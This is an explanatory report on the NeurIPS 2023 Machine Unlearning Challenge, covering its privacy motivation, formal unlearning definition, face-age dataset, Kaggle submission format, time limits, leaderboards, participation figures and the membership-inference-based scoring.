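# The NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Challenge: announcement, task design and Kaggle format

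## The announcement, the organisers and the timetable

The NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Challenge was a public contest in removing the influence of chosen training examples from a trained machine learning model. A team of fourteen researchers, half of them affiliated with Google, announced it in June 2023. They ran it that autumn on Kaggle, a Google-owned website that hosts data science contests, as part of the competition track of NeurIPS, one of the largest annual machine learning conferences. All entrants worked on the same scenario, in which a model had learned to estimate people's ages from photographs of their faces and some of those people then wanted their photographs removed. In their abstract in the NeurIPS (2023) list of accepted contests, the organisers said that, as far as they knew, it was the first competition on machine unlearning.

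### Why deleting the record is not enough

When a person asks a company to delete a photograph, the company can easily remove the file from its database. But if a model has already trained on the photograph, deleting the file does not change the model. Training slightly adjusts the model's weights, the millions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an answer, in response to every example. No particular group of weights holds the photograph, so it cannot be found and erased like a file. Pedregosa and Triantafillou (2023), in *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge*, therefore treated full erasure as both removing the data from wherever it is stored and removing its influence from anything built with it.

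The leftover influence can itself be a privacy problem. A membership inference attack tries to tell from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. The simplest kind works because models tend to give more confident predictions on examples they trained on than on new ones. The attacker feeds in a photograph and guesses that it was in the training data if the model gives the right answer high confidence. Pedregosa and Triantafillou cite research in which such attacks were, in some cases, highly accurate. So even after a face is deleted from the database, an outsider with access to the model can still work out that it was once there. If the model was trained on the patients of a single clinic, that alone could reveal a diagnosis.

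The same attack can be used to check deletion. If the model has forgotten a photograph, the attacker should be unable to infer that it was in the training data. But a failed attack is good evidence of forgetting only if the attack was strong, because a weak one also fails against models that have forgotten nothing. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) make this point about their own scoring in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, the organisers' report on the contest.

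Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain examples, called the forget set. The rest of the training examples, which the model may keep using, are the retain set. Unlearning starts from the original model, which trained on everything, and produces the unlearned model. The unlearned model is judged against the retrained model, which is trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

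Retraining without the forget set is the standard because the resulting model never saw that data. But large models are expensive to train, and deletion requests keep arriving, so a company would have to keep retraining. An unlearning algorithm is meant to get close to the same result by adjusting the existing model, with much less computation. Pedregosa and Triantafillou describe forgetting, accuracy and speed as conflicting aims. Full retraining achieves the first two but is slow. Adding random noise to the weights is quick and makes the model forget, but it also damages what the model should retain.

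The organisers released a formal definition when the contest opened, in the NeurIPS Unlearning Competition's *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023). Write D for the training data, S for the forget set, A for the training procedure and U for the unlearning algorithm. The original model is then A(D), the retrained model is A(D∖S), and the unlearned model is U(A(D), S, D). Chance enters into training, through the starting weights and the order of the examples, so each of these is really a spread of possible models. U is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

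Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ,

and if the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, the two spreads are identical and nobody could tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. When ε is 0.5 and δ is zero, no outcome is more than about 1.65 times as likely under one procedure as under the other. For neural networks, the only known way to reach zero is to retrain all or part of the model, so the contest dealt with approximate unlearning, where the aim is a small ε at a fraction of the cost.

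This definition takes its form from differential privacy, which guarantees that no single training example has much influence on the model. Differential privacy is a stronger requirement and usually reduces accuracy. Unlearning only has to deal with the examples that somebody wants removed, so the hope is that it will reduce accuracy less. The organisers' version is also weaker than the earlier definitions of unlearning it draws on, because it concerns one fixed dataset and one fixed forget set, whereas the earlier ones covered the worst case. Meeting it shows that an algorithm can forget the people in that forget set, but not that it could forget others.

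### The post of 29 June 2023

Fabian Pedregosa and Eleni Triantafillou, research scientists at Google, announced the contest on the company's research blog on 29 June 2023. They gave privacy as the main motive, but said unlearning could also remove mislabelled, outdated or manipulated data from a model and perhaps correct unfair treatment of some groups.

Much of the post is a complaint about how unlearning was measured. Some papers reported the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set, others its distance from a retrained model, and others the error rate of a membership inference attack. These measures are not interchangeable. A model that misclassified every photograph in the forget set might seem, on a crude reading of the first measure, to have forgotten them perfectly. But it would be easy to distinguish from a retrained model, which classifies many of them correctly because it has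 learned about faces in general. Pedregosa and Triantafillou argued that nobody could compare methods directly because papers used different measures, and they called this "a serious impediment to progress in the field".

The organisers wanted to standardise how unlearning algorithms are evaluated, so that their strengths and weaknesses could be compared directly. They also wanted to encourage new methods by letting anyone enter.

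The first of these goals became more modest fairly quickly. In the evaluation document, dated August 2023, the organisers wrote that designing a measure for unlearning was as much a research project as unlearning itself, and that they did not claim theirs was perfect. In their 2024 report, Triantafillou and colleagues described the aim as starting "a dialogue on rigorous evaluation methods". This seems more realistic. If nobody knows how to measure the influence of training data on a model, or how much of it remains after unlearning, one contest was unlikely to settle the matter.

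The Google post did not name any law, but the contest's own website, Machine Unlearning Competition (2023), invoked the "right to be forgotten", which it traced to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Canada's Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act. The press article *Google launches "machine unlearning" competition to protect data privacy* (Cooke, 2023) presented unlearning as a way to comply with the GDPR's right to erasure.

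Pedregosa later explained the origin of the phrase in a talk on the contest, using the slides *Machine Unlearning*, by Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues. A Spaniard, Mario Costeja González, had run into financial trouble in 1998, and a newspaper notice about the auction of his property kept appearing when people searched for his name. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld his right to have Google remove the link. That case concerned search results, which a company can delete one at a time. The slides then introduce the contest's question of what to do when the information is inside a model.

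### The organisers and the NeurIPS track

NeurIPS listed fourteen organisers. Eleni Triantafillou, Pedregosa, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Vincent Dumoulin worked at Google DeepMind, and Peter Kairouz at Google Research. Meghdad Kurmanji, Kairan Zhao and Peter Triantafillou came from the University of Warwick, Julio Jacques Junior and Sergio Escalera from the University of Barcelona, and Lisheng Sun from Université Paris-Saclay. Ioannis Mitliagkas of the University of Montreal and Isabelle Guyon of Paris-Saclay also worked at Google DeepMind. Jun Wan was at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and researchers must apply to him for the face photographs the contest used.

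Guyon, Escalera, Sun and Wan also listed ChaLearn, which runs machine learning contests, as an affiliation. The mix suited the project, which needed people with experience in unlearning, differential privacy and running contests. The 2024 report has a fifteenth author, Jamie Hayes of Google DeepMind. The requested citation in *Evaluation code for the NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning competition*, by Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues, adds three more names, including Walter Reade of Kaggle.

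The competition track chose its competitions by peer review. Organisers had to submit a proposal of up to eight pages by 27 April 2023, and a committee judged it on scientific relevance, soundness of evaluation and logistics, including the plan for attracting entrants. Decisions were due on 24 May. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Competitions*, by the track's chairs (Ciccone, Qin and Albrecht, 2023), listed the twenty successful proposals on 14 June, so the unlearning contest was official two weeks before Google's post.

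Acceptance gave each contest a session at the conference, where winning teams could present their work. NeurIPS left prize money to the organisers and sponsors. According to the NeurIPS (2023) call for proposals, the organisers of each contest also had to submit an analysis of the results to the conference's 2024 track for datasets and benchmarks, a requirement that was new in 2023. Reviewers there could see the original proposal, and the organisers would have to justify any departure from it.

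### The timetable, planned and actual

| Step | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Starting kit | none published | 28 June 2023 |
| Opening for entries | mid-July, later mid-August | 11 September 2023 |
| Close of entries | mid-September, later mid-November, then 27 November | 27 or 30 November 2023 |
| Session at NeurIPS | 10–16 December | 15 December 2023 |
| Release of the scoring code | none published | May 2024 |
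| Findings paper | 2024 | June 2024 |

The starting kit, a notebook of practice code, came out on time. The contest site dates it to 28 June, while Google's post of 29 June presents it as new that day. But the contest did not open as planned. On 11 July Kalpin (2023), in *When the competition starts*, asked on the contest's mailing list where to register and what the deadlines were. Another subscriber answered but said he had no official role.

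On 31 July, Pedregosa (2023) explained the delay to the list in *An update on the start date of the competition*, writing that "legal issues are currently slowing us down" and that the team now aimed for mid-August. He did not say what the issues were. The competition had still not opened by 2 September, when a subscriber pointed out that a month had gone by without news. On 11 September, Triantafillou (2023) announced in *Competition launched!* that Kaggle was open for entries and would stay open until 27 November.

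It is unclear how long the organisers meant the contest to last. The June post gives a two-month run, from mid-July to mid-September. On 31 July, Pedregosa promised that the delay would not affect the duration and that the contest would "still run for three months". A leftover line on the website also gives three months, from mid-August to mid-November. Perhaps the team had lengthened the plan in July without announcing it, or perhaps one of the two figures was a mistake. The contest ran from 11 September to 27 November, exactly eleven weeks, which was more than the two months announced in June and a little less than the three promised in July.

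Sources also differ on how late the contest opened. The delay was about eight weeks according to the published dates, but three months according to the slides from Pedregosa's talk. An earlier start date in the original proposal would explain the difference, but that is a guess, and the published dates are safer to rely on.

The sources give different closing dates. The launch message, the website and a mailing-list reply from Eleni Triantafillou on 12 September all give 27 November, but the 2024 report gives 30 November. A three-day extension would explain the difference, and the report was written after the contest, but it does not mention an extension and the website still shows the earlier date. Either way, the contest did not follow the conference's advice to finish by the end of October "at the absolute latest".

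The conference session took place about two weeks later, on the morning of Friday 15 December. *NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Competition* (Triantafillou, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2023) lists a three-hour programme. Kairouz explained the scoring, several of the top entrants presented their algorithms alongside Pedregosa, and a panel that included outside researchers closed the session. The organisers kept parts of the scoring method secret during the contest and published the scoring code in May 2024. Their findings paper followed in June.

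### Whether there was a second edition

The August 2023 evaluation document refers to "future iterations of the challenge", so the organisers evidently had more than one round in mind. No sign of a second round has appeared by late 2026. None of the sixteen contests that NeurIPS (2026) accepted for this year's conference is on unlearning, and at least seventeen of the eighteen in the NeurIPS (2025) programme were on other topics.

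Other groups have since run unlearning contests on different kinds of model. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) asked entrants to remove sensitive information from large language models. Its organisers observed that most earlier unlearning work dealt with classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers as the age predictor does, whereas a language model can produce almost any text. The workshop papers in CVF's *Unlearning and Model Editing Workshop and Challenge* (2025) include one by Kartik Thakral and seven co-authors on a Generative Machine Unlearning Challenge at the International Conference on Computer Vision in October 2025. None of the eight helped organise the 2023 contest.

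## The task: making an age predictor forget some faces

The contest's age predictor sorted photographs of faces into ten age groups. Entrants had to write one function that would make it forget some of the people in the photographs.

The starting kit of the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Challenge specified the inputs and output of this function in June 2023. The function receives the original model, the retain set, the forget set and a validation set of images that the model did not train on. It must return the same network with new weights. An algorithm can ignore some of these inputs. The kit's example just trains the original model on the retain set for five more epochs. This can work to some extent because a network that keeps training on some examples gradually loses what it learned from others.

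### The photographs

The faces came from CASIA-SURF, a dataset that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) built to train systems that detect faked faces, such as a printed photograph held up to unlock a phone. They filmed 1,000 Chinese people indoors with a camera that recorded colour, depth and infrared at once. Each person appears in one genuine clip and six fake ones, in which someone holds a printout of the face with the eyes, nose or mouth cut out. The team kept every tenth frame, which left 492,522 images, and blacked out everything except the face. Two of the contest's organisers, Jun Wan and Sergio Escalera, had helped build the dataset, which may be why the contest used it.

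The contest used only a small part of it. The organisers did not publish exact counts, but Triantafillou and colleagues later cut a second dataset down to 30,400 images so that it would be the same size. They split that dataset 80/10/10 into training, validation and test images, following the contest's protocol. On these figures, the contest had roughly 24,300 training images and about 3,000 each for validation and testing. The forget set was about 2% of the training images, so just under 500. (The second dataset had 23,853 images to retain and 467 to forget.)

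It is less clear how the organisers got from 492,522 images to about 30,400. They describe the images as natural photographs of faces, which suggests that they used only the colour frames from the genuine clips. One in 21 of the videos is a genuine clip. If all clips were equally long, the genuine ones would yield about 23,500 images, which is in the right range. If all 1,000 people were included, each contributed about 30 photographs, and the forget set contained about 20 people.

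### Why the organisers split by person

The organisers put all of each person's training photographs in either the forget set or the retain set. This matches how deletion requests work, since a person who asks for deletion wants all of their photographs removed. It also keeps the task from being trivial, because frames from one short video look very alike. If the organisers had picked individual photographs at random, most frames of each "forgotten" face would have stayed in the retain set, and the retrained model would have learned the face from those. It would then have treated the forgotten frames much as the original model did, so an entry that did nothing might have come close to the standard.

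The accuracy figures fit this explanation. In the organisers' later analysis, the retrained model classified 85.6% of the forget set correctly, while the original model classified 96.43% of the test set correctly. In the starting kit, where the forget set consists of unrelated pictures, the corresponding figures are almost equal, at 88.2% and 88.3%. The forget set's unusual mix of ages could explain some of the gap in the contest, but unfamiliar faces probably explain some of it too.

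However, the precaution may not have covered the validation and test sets. Triantafillou and colleagues write that they first divided the data into training, validation and test sets uniformly at random, and separated people only when they divided the training set. If they drew individual photographs, other photographs of the forgotten people were in the validation and test sets. An algorithm could then have relearned a forgotten face from the validation images it received, and at least one leading entry, by the team Algorithmic Amnesiacs, did train on those images. The test accuracy would also be inflated, because it would partly measure the model's performance on people it was trained on. *Towards Machine Unlearning Benchmarks* (2023), which introduced another dataset of faces labelled by age, avoided this problem by also keeping the people in the forget set out of the unseen images used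 for evaluation.

### A forget set drawn almost entirely from one age group

The ten age groups differ greatly in size, and class 0 is by far the most common. The retain set has a similar mix to the full training data, but the forget set contains only the first two classes and is mostly class 0. The organisers did not say which ages class 0 covers, but people in their twenties are a reasonable guess, since they made up about half of the people in CASIA-SURF. The organisers also did not say whether they chose the forget set's mix deliberately. With only about 20 people to forget, a random draw could easily have missed the rare groups.

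This makes the task easier in one respect. The retain set has plenty of other class 0 faces, so losing 20 people barely changes the model's performance on that age group. The contest did not test what happens when the forget set includes most of an age group, such as the people over 70. The retrained model might then become much worse at recognising old faces, and a good algorithm would have to reproduce that loss.

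Entrants could also tailor their code to the imbalance. During retraining, Seif Eddine Achour's third-placed entry gave full weight to mistakes on the most common class and one-twentieth of that weight to mistakes on all other classes. He had hard-coded this rule for ten classes with this distribution, and Triantafillou and colleagues had to remove it before they could run his method on other data.

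The skew may make forgetting harder in another respect. *FaLW* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with increasingly lopsided forget sets. Existing methods tended to forget too little of the classes that dominated the forget set and too much of the rare ones, where the unlearned model became less confident than a retrained one. If this carries over to faces, the contest mostly tested whether algorithms could avoid forgetting too little. It may not, because CIFAR-100 itself is balanced, unlike the contest's training data.

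Yu and colleagues also point out that researchers usually pick forget sets at random from balanced data, whereas real deletion requests are often skewed. They present their study as the first to examine skewed requests. The contest had already used a very skewed forget set in 2023, but its organisers did not vary the skew to test its effect.

### The original model

The age predictor was a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers. It is distinguished by shortcuts that carry information past some of the layers, which makes deep networks easier to train. The model is small by today's standards.

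The organisers trained the age predictor for 30 epochs. To deal with the class imbalance, they gave each class a weight of one divided by its number of training images, so that an error on a rare age group counted for more than an error on a common one. Without such weights, a model can reach a respectable accuracy by predicting class 0 too often and never properly learning the rare groups.

The organisers trained the network without data augmentation, the common practice of randomly altering images during training, for example by cropping or flipping them. The network therefore saw the same pictures in every epoch, which probably made them easier to memorise.

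The finished model correctly classified 98.98% of the training images and 96.43% of the test images. Because the gap is only about 2.5 percentage points, whether the model gets a photograph right reveals little about whether it trained on that photograph. But the gap would have been wider on new faces if the test set did contain other frames of people in the training set. Both accuracies are also calculated over all images, and one age group is so dominant that they reveal little about accuracy on the rare groups.

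### What changed between June and September

The contest that opened in September differed from the one Pedregosa and Triantafillou had announced. They had said that the starting kit would include a practice dataset of synthetic faces, and that the organisers would judge entries on several datasets of real faces. Instead, the kit used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and the organisers judged entries on CASIA-SURF alone.

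The challenge changed from using several datasets to using one, but the website of the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Challenge still refers to "real face datasets". The plural may refer to the two splits of CASIA-SURF, one for the public leaderboard and one for the final ranking. The second split used a different random seed but had the same general properties, so it tested whether an algorithm had been tuned too closely to one forget set, but not whether it worked on other kinds of photograph.

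The organisers do not seem to have explained either change. The practical effect was that entrants, who never saw the contest's faces, practised on a rather different problem:

| | Starting kit | Contest |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | Faces (CASIA-SURF) |
| Training images | 50,000 | About 24,300 (estimate) |
| Forget set | 10%, individual images | About 2%, whole people |
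| Balance of classes | Even | One class dominates |
| Data augmentation | Yes | No |
| Original model's accuracy, training / test | 99.5% / 88.3% | 98.98% / 96.43% |

The kit contained everything needed to try out an idea: a trained ResNet-18, the example algorithm, a retrained model for comparison and a simple membership inference attack. The attack uses the model's loss on an image, a measure of how wrong its prediction is, to classify the image as coming from the forget set or the test set. Random guessing would be right half the time. The attack was right 57.9% of the time against the original model, 51.2% after the example algorithm had run, and 50.2% against the retrained model.

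On this score, five epochs of ordinary training look almost as good as retraining from scratch. That is hard to believe, and the organisers wrote in the notebook that they did not expect the example to do very well on most measures. They also warned that entries would face a different test. Class imbalance could distort the simple attack too, so the score would have been even less informative on the contest's faces.

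Entrants waited weeks to learn how much the CIFAR-10 practice problem differed from the contest problem. On 2 August, Suliman (2023), *Size ratio of the forget and retain sets*, asked how large the forget set would be. Eleni Triantafillou replied on 12 September, the day after the contest opened, with a reference to the newly released evaluation document. The same day, she told another entrant that conclusions from practice "may not transfer well" if the data, model or forget set were very different (Mai, 2023, *Hidden dataset*). By that standard, CIFAR-10 was a poor guide to the contest, although it was good enough for finding bugs.

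### How realistic the scenario was

Pedregosa and Triantafillou called the scenario realistic, and in some ways it was. A small minority of the people in the data each wanted all of their photographs removed, and the model had to keep working for everyone else. Many earlier tests of unlearning removed randomly chosen pictures from a standard dataset, which is less like a real deletion request.

The scale was much less realistic. Kaggle gave each entry eight hours for 512 runs, or about 56 seconds per run. The organisers put this limit at roughly a fifth of the time needed to retrain, so retraining must have taken about five minutes. A company with a model this small would just retrain it instead of using unlearning. The organisers could hardly have used a much larger model, though, because their scoring required hundreds of retrained ones. The contest is best seen as a scaled-down experiment,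 which leaves open whether its results hold for models that take much longer to retrain.

The organisers acknowledged in the competition's evaluation document that they were studying one dataset, one architecture and one type of forget set, and said they could not guarantee that the results would apply elsewhere. The choice of forget set alone can change which method looks better, so a ranking based on one type is weak evidence about the others. *Challenging Forgets* (2024) compared methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using both random forget sets and sets chosen to be as hard as possible to forget. It scored each method by its average gap from a retrained model across four measures, so lower is better. With 1% of the data to forget, fine-tuning scored 3.67 on the random sets, against 4.07 for a method that retrains only the last few layers. On the hardest sets, fine-tuning did worse, scoring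 4.36 against 1.73.

Entrants also had no say in how the original model was trained. A company that expects deletion requests can, for example, divide its data among several smaller models, so that it only has to retrain the ones that used the deleted photographs. It can also save copies of the model during training and go back to one from before it was trained on them. In *Training History Availability for Unlearning*, Van Waerebeke (2023) asked the organisers about such saved copies and about records of when the model had trained on each example, arguing that both would be fairly easy to obtain in most real cases. Triantafillou confirmed that entrants would get neither and agreed that this ruled out some approaches, but thought there were plenty of ideas left to try in a first contest.

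Van Waerebeke's objection seems right for companies that train their own models and plan ahead. But the developers of many existing models kept no such records, and for those models the contest's starting point is realistic.

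## How an entry ran on Kaggle, its limits and who took part

In an ordinary Kaggle contest, entrants download a dataset, work on it on their own computers and upload predictions. In the unlearning contest, they uploaded a notebook, a document of runnable Python code, and Kaggle ran it on photographs. Entrants never saw the photographs, the original model, the retrained models or the scoring code.

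### Why the organisers hid so much

The organizers of the NeurIPS Unlearning Competition gave entrants a written description of the scoring. Until the contest ended, they withheld the attacks that tried to tell unlearned models from retrained ones, and the function that turned a model's output into a single number for those attacks. Triantafillou and colleagues explain that they wanted algorithms that would still do well if the test had been designed a little differently, rather than algorithms tailored to its details.

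This can only have worked in part, because entrants could learn by trial and error what raised their scores without knowing how the test worked. Every valid entry got a score, so they could change their code and see whether the score went up. Sebastian Oleszko, who came fourth, tuned his method this way. In their findings paper, Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that entrants developed their methods by iterating on this one measure, which the older methods in the comparison were not built for.

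The organisers do not give a separate reason for hiding the faces and models, but they could hardly have released them. With the retain set at home, an entrant could have retrained a model properly, taken as long as necessary and uploaded the finished weights. The slides by Triantafillou and colleagues list two "nightmare scenarios" for the contest, and one is that entrants find a back door and "win without really unlearning". (The other is that the problem is too hard and nobody beats the baseline.)

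Entrants could not see the data, so testing an algorithm took time and guesswork. Marco Mai, who was new to Kaggle, asked on the mailing list how to do it. Eleni Triantafillou suggested that he both submit notebooks to Kaggle and debug offline on another dataset, such as CIFAR-10. Kaggle allowed only five submissions a day, and its error messages, she wrote, "aren't always very helpful". Feedback was also slow, since a full entry could run for up to eight hours.

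The prizewinner toshi_k (2024), in *Kaggleで賞金200万円ゲットした話* ("How I won two million yen on Kaggle"), describes what made the contest hard. He complains that entrants did not know what code had trained the original model. The organisers had published its architecture, the number of epochs and the use of class weights, but not settings such as the learning rate. They also supplied a file of class weights, but using it made the score worse, and toshi_k does not explain why. He also complains that the baseline was too strong. Training on the retain set for one epoch scored well, but adding a second epoch, the obvious first improvement, lowered the score.

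### From one notebook to 512 models

The organisers provided a starting notebook that loaded the data. Triantafillou recommended that entrants replace only the contents of its `unlearning` function. According to the challenge's *Starting kit now available* (2023), the practice code released in June had the same interface as the contest, so a function written for CIFAR-10 should have needed few changes to run on the contest's face images.

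Kaggle ran the submitted notebook on a machine with a graphics processor (GPU), calling its unlearning function 512 times. Each run started from the same original model, with the same retain set and forget set, and produced one unlearned model. The scoring system then compared these 512 models with 512 retrained ones, which the organisers had trained once and used for every entry. It needed many models of each kind because it compared the range of answers each kind gives, and almost nothing can be learned about that range from a single pair.

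One participant, Mohit Gurnani, asked whether the 512 runs used 512 different splits of the data, to test whether an algorithm worked on more than one forget set. Triantafillou replied that they all used the same split. The resulting models therefore differed only through chance, including any random noise that the algorithm added to the weights.

For this to work as intended, the runs must also be independent of one another. *NeurIPS 2023 Competition*, an account by Ahn, Lee and colleagues, whose team came eighth, describes them as "512 independent runs". The phrase describes the scoring, though, and neither the launch message nor the evaluation document explicitly forbids saving work from one run and reusing it in the next.

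Such a rule would have mattered a great deal. If each run could take about a fifth of the time needed for retraining, all 512 together could take as long as roughly 100 full retrainings. An entrant free to share work between runs could have used that time to train about 100 models from scratch and submitted about five copies of each. These would have been real retrained models, or close to it if the entrant guessed the training settings well, and might have scored very highly without any unlearning. There is no sign that anybody did this.

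toshi_k's team may have used a milder form of sharing. One member, MarvelWorld, relabelled some of the photographs in the forget set by comparing the predictions of three models: the original, a fine-tuned one and one trained from scratch. toshi_k does not explain whether the team retrained the last two in every run. Training them only once would have saved a lot of time, but all the runs would then have depended on the same two models. The organisers could not reproduce this entry and left it out of their analysis.

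The same team also showed that the 512 models could come from more than one method. Its best entry contained 246 models made by toshi_k's method and 266 made by MarvelWorld's.

### Fitting each run into 56 seconds

The eight-hour limit applied to all runs combined, an average of about 56 seconds per run, so an entry could spend longer on some runs if it spent less on others.

The NeurIPS Unlearning Competition justified the cut-off, about 20% of the retraining time, on the grounds that unlearning will generally forget less well than retraining and so has to be much faster to be worth using. Speed counted only as pass or fail, so an algorithm that needed ten seconds per run got no credit over one that needed 55, and entrants had an incentive to use as much of the allowed time as they could.

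The original model trained for 30 epochs, so 20% comes to about six epochs. The slides by Triantafillou and colleagues instead put the cutoff for elimination at 10% of the training time, which would be three epochs. The higher figure is more credible because both the evaluation document and the findings paper give it, and because the winning team, fanchuan, could run six epochs before it tried to speed up its entry.

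fanchuan then got to eight epochs by enlarging its batches. A network in training does not adjust its weights after every image. It processes a batch of images together and makes one adjustment for the whole batch. GPUs handle many images in parallel, so larger batches usually get through a dataset faster. The slides give the change as from 64 images to 258, which may be a slip for 256, the more usual size. If the retain set had about 23,850 images, this cut the number of adjustments per epoch from roughly 370 to a little over 90. The team therefore got two more passes over the data but made only about a third as many adjustments in total, and judged that worthwhile.

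This also shows a weakness of a limit set in seconds. Eight epochs is more than a quarter of the original training, but fanchuan fitted them into a fifth of the time, partly through better engineering. Retraining with larger batches would presumably have been faster too.

Other leading entries used fewer epochs. The figures below are for training on the retain set in a single run. They come from the slides and from the accounts by toshi_k and by Ahn and colleagues.

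| Final place | Entrant | Epochs per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fanchuan | 8 |
| 2 | Kookmin University team | 5 |
| 3 | Seif Eddine Achour | 4 |
| 4 | Sebastian Oleszko | 3.2 |
| 5 | toshi_k and MarvelWorld | 3 or 1, depending on the method |
| 8 | Ahn and colleagues | 5 |

Among the top five teams, those that used more epochs placed higher. This is only weak evidence that more epochs helped, because the methods differ in almost every other respect and the eighth-placed team used as many epochs as the second. But the pattern seems surprising given toshi_k's observation that a second epoch made the baseline worse.

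This is probably because these entries altered the model before training it again. Oleszko reset 99% of its parameters, and the Kookmin team reset 30% of the weights in its convolutional filters, the parts that pick out visual patterns. A model damaged like this needs several epochs to become accurate again, whereas the baseline starts from a model that already works. For Achour, the damage took almost no time, so he could use nearly the whole allowance for repair. Ahn and colleagues divided their five epochs into three or four rounds and reset some layers at the start of each. In their test, two rounds of two epochs scored 0.0844, against 0.0680 for a single round of two epochs. Part of that gain may come from the extra training.

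Oleszko thought his 3.2 epochs were "maybe not optimal". Entrants had few submissions a day and no access to the photographs, so they had little chance to find the best use of the time.

Shibata, Murakami and Yamauchi (2025), in *複数データセットを用いたマシンアンラーニング手法の性能比較に関する実験的検討* (an experimental comparison of unlearning methods on several datasets), later timed the top five methods on a single computer with a fast modern GPU. They used the contest's face dataset and, as in the contest, had the methods forget 2% of the data. (They say the contest's forget set was 15 randomly chosen people, but the image counts suggest about 20.) Retraining took 57.1 seconds, and the five methods took between 5.8 and 9.6 seconds, or 10% to 17% of that. All five would have met a 20% limit, but even the fastest would have just missed a 10% one.

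The speed advantage was less reliable under other conditions. When Shibata and colleagues reduced the forget set to 0.5% of the data, the winner's method still took 8.9 seconds, but Oleszko's went from 7.3 seconds to 48.3, about two thirds of the retraining time. On CIFAR-10 with 2% to forget, the five methods took 17% to 25% of the retraining time, and three exceeded the contest's limit. These timings don't directly test the original entries, because Shibata and colleagues retuned the training settings, stopped each method when its accuracy levelled off, and used only toshi_k's half of the fifth-placed entry. Still, the timings suggest that a method fast enough for this contest could lose much of its advantage on a different deletion request.

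### Leaderboards, prizes and the missing medals

The public leaderboard showed scores on the first split of the photographs while the contest was open. The private leaderboard, which decided the prizes, showed scores from rerunning the methods after the contest closed, on the second split and with a new original model.

Kaggle contests commonly work this way, and the precaution was especially useful here. A team making five submissions a day for eleven weeks could collect nearly 400 scores on the same forget set. Chance affected every run, so identical code could score differently each time. Ahn and colleagues, for example, report an average of 0.0939 for one of their two algorithms and a best result of 0.1020. An entrant could therefore climb the public leaderboard just by resubmitting, but would have lost that advantage on the new split.

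The Kaggle ranking also changed slightly between the preliminary and official results. Ahn and colleagues moved from ninth place to eighth, and they do not say why.

toshi_k gives the prizes as $10,000 for first place, then $9,000, $8,000, $7,000 and $6,000, with $5,000 each for sixth and seventh. That adds up to $50,000, and he names Google as the sponsor. This is a winner's account and not an official list, but the number of prizes agrees with other sources. The Euclid Team, whose members worked on the sixth-placed entry, also mention seven winners, as do Shibata and colleagues.

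The contest offered no points or medals. Kaggle usually awards these to high finishers, and they count towards a user's standing on the site, so they are a large part of why many regulars enter. Sambit Mukherjee asked why there were none in a reply to Triantafillou's launch message and predicted that "This will dramatically reduce participation", but nobody answered him in that thread.

It is hard to know whether he was right, since the contest was never run with medals for comparison. toshi_k, by contrast, won money in this contest and another without medals, and recommends such contests to people who find no medal contest that appeals to them. He also valued the chance to present at a major conference.

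### How many people took part

The competition drew 5,161 registrations, according to slides by Triantafillou and colleagues. About a quarter of those who registered took part, or 1,338 people from 72 countries. It was the first competition for 500 of them, and 44 of these newcomers finished in the top 100. Experience on Kaggle may have helped less than usual because nobody could examine the data.

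The number of teams is less certain. In their findings paper, Triantafillou and colleagues give 1,121 in the detailed figures but "nearly 1,200" in the abstract. Ahn and colleagues report placing eighth out of 1,188 teams, which is closer to the abstract's figure. There seem to have been two different counts, and none of these sources explains the difference. The figure of 1,121 is better to use because it appears with the other detailed statistics in both the paper and the slides. On that count, at least 900 of the teams must have had only one member.

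The organisers also report 1,923 submissions without defining the term. That is fewer than two per team, which seems very low for a contest that allowed five a day. Ahn and colleagues alone list scores for more than a dozen variants of their method. The total may leave out many attempts, but the published figures don't show what it includes. The Euclid Team write of "1120 submissions", but they have probably confused submissions with teams, since the number of teams is very close to that figure.

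About 40% of the leaderboard scored above the fine-tuning baseline, which the organisers had feared nobody would beat. But this figure probably overstates how many entrants found a better method. The baseline was in the starting notebook, so anyone could submit it unchanged, and its score varied between runs. Ahn and colleagues measured it at 0.0464 ± 0.0031. Some entries just above the baseline may have been unchanged copies that scored higher by chance.

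## How entries were scored, and how well the scoring held up

One unlearned model is not enough to judge whether the unlearning worked. Suppose the model assigns 97% confidence to the correct age group for a face it was meant to forget. A model retrained without that face might assign 90% on one run and 99% on the next, so the 97% could be a trace of the deleted photograph or ordinary variation. The contest therefore tested how easily 512 unlearned models could be distinguished, as a group, from 512 retrained ones.

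### From the definition to a test

Under the organisers' definition, the probabilities of any outcome after unlearning and after retraining may differ by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ for rare exceptions. Nobody can check this directly for a neural network, because an outcome is a setting of millions of weights. The definition is modelled on differential privacy, and researchers in that field already had an indirect test.

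Imagine an auditor who receives one model and must guess whether it is unlearned or retrained. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of retrained models that the auditor calls unlearned, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of unlearned models that the auditor calls retrained. In 2015 Peter Kairouz, later one of the organisers, had shown with two colleagues how differential privacy limits these rates. Triantafillou and colleagues adapted the result to unlearning. If an algorithm meets the definition, then for every possible auditor

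FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ, and FNR + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ.

When ε and δ are small, no auditor can make both errors rare, whatever their computing power. Conversely, an auditor who does make both errors rare shows that ε must be large. Solving the two inequalities for ε gives the contest's estimate (with natural logarithms):

ε = max{log((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), log((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR)}.

A low estimate does not guarantee that the true ε is low, because a better auditor might have revealed a larger one. The organisers also calculated the error rates without a margin for sampling error, to save computing time.

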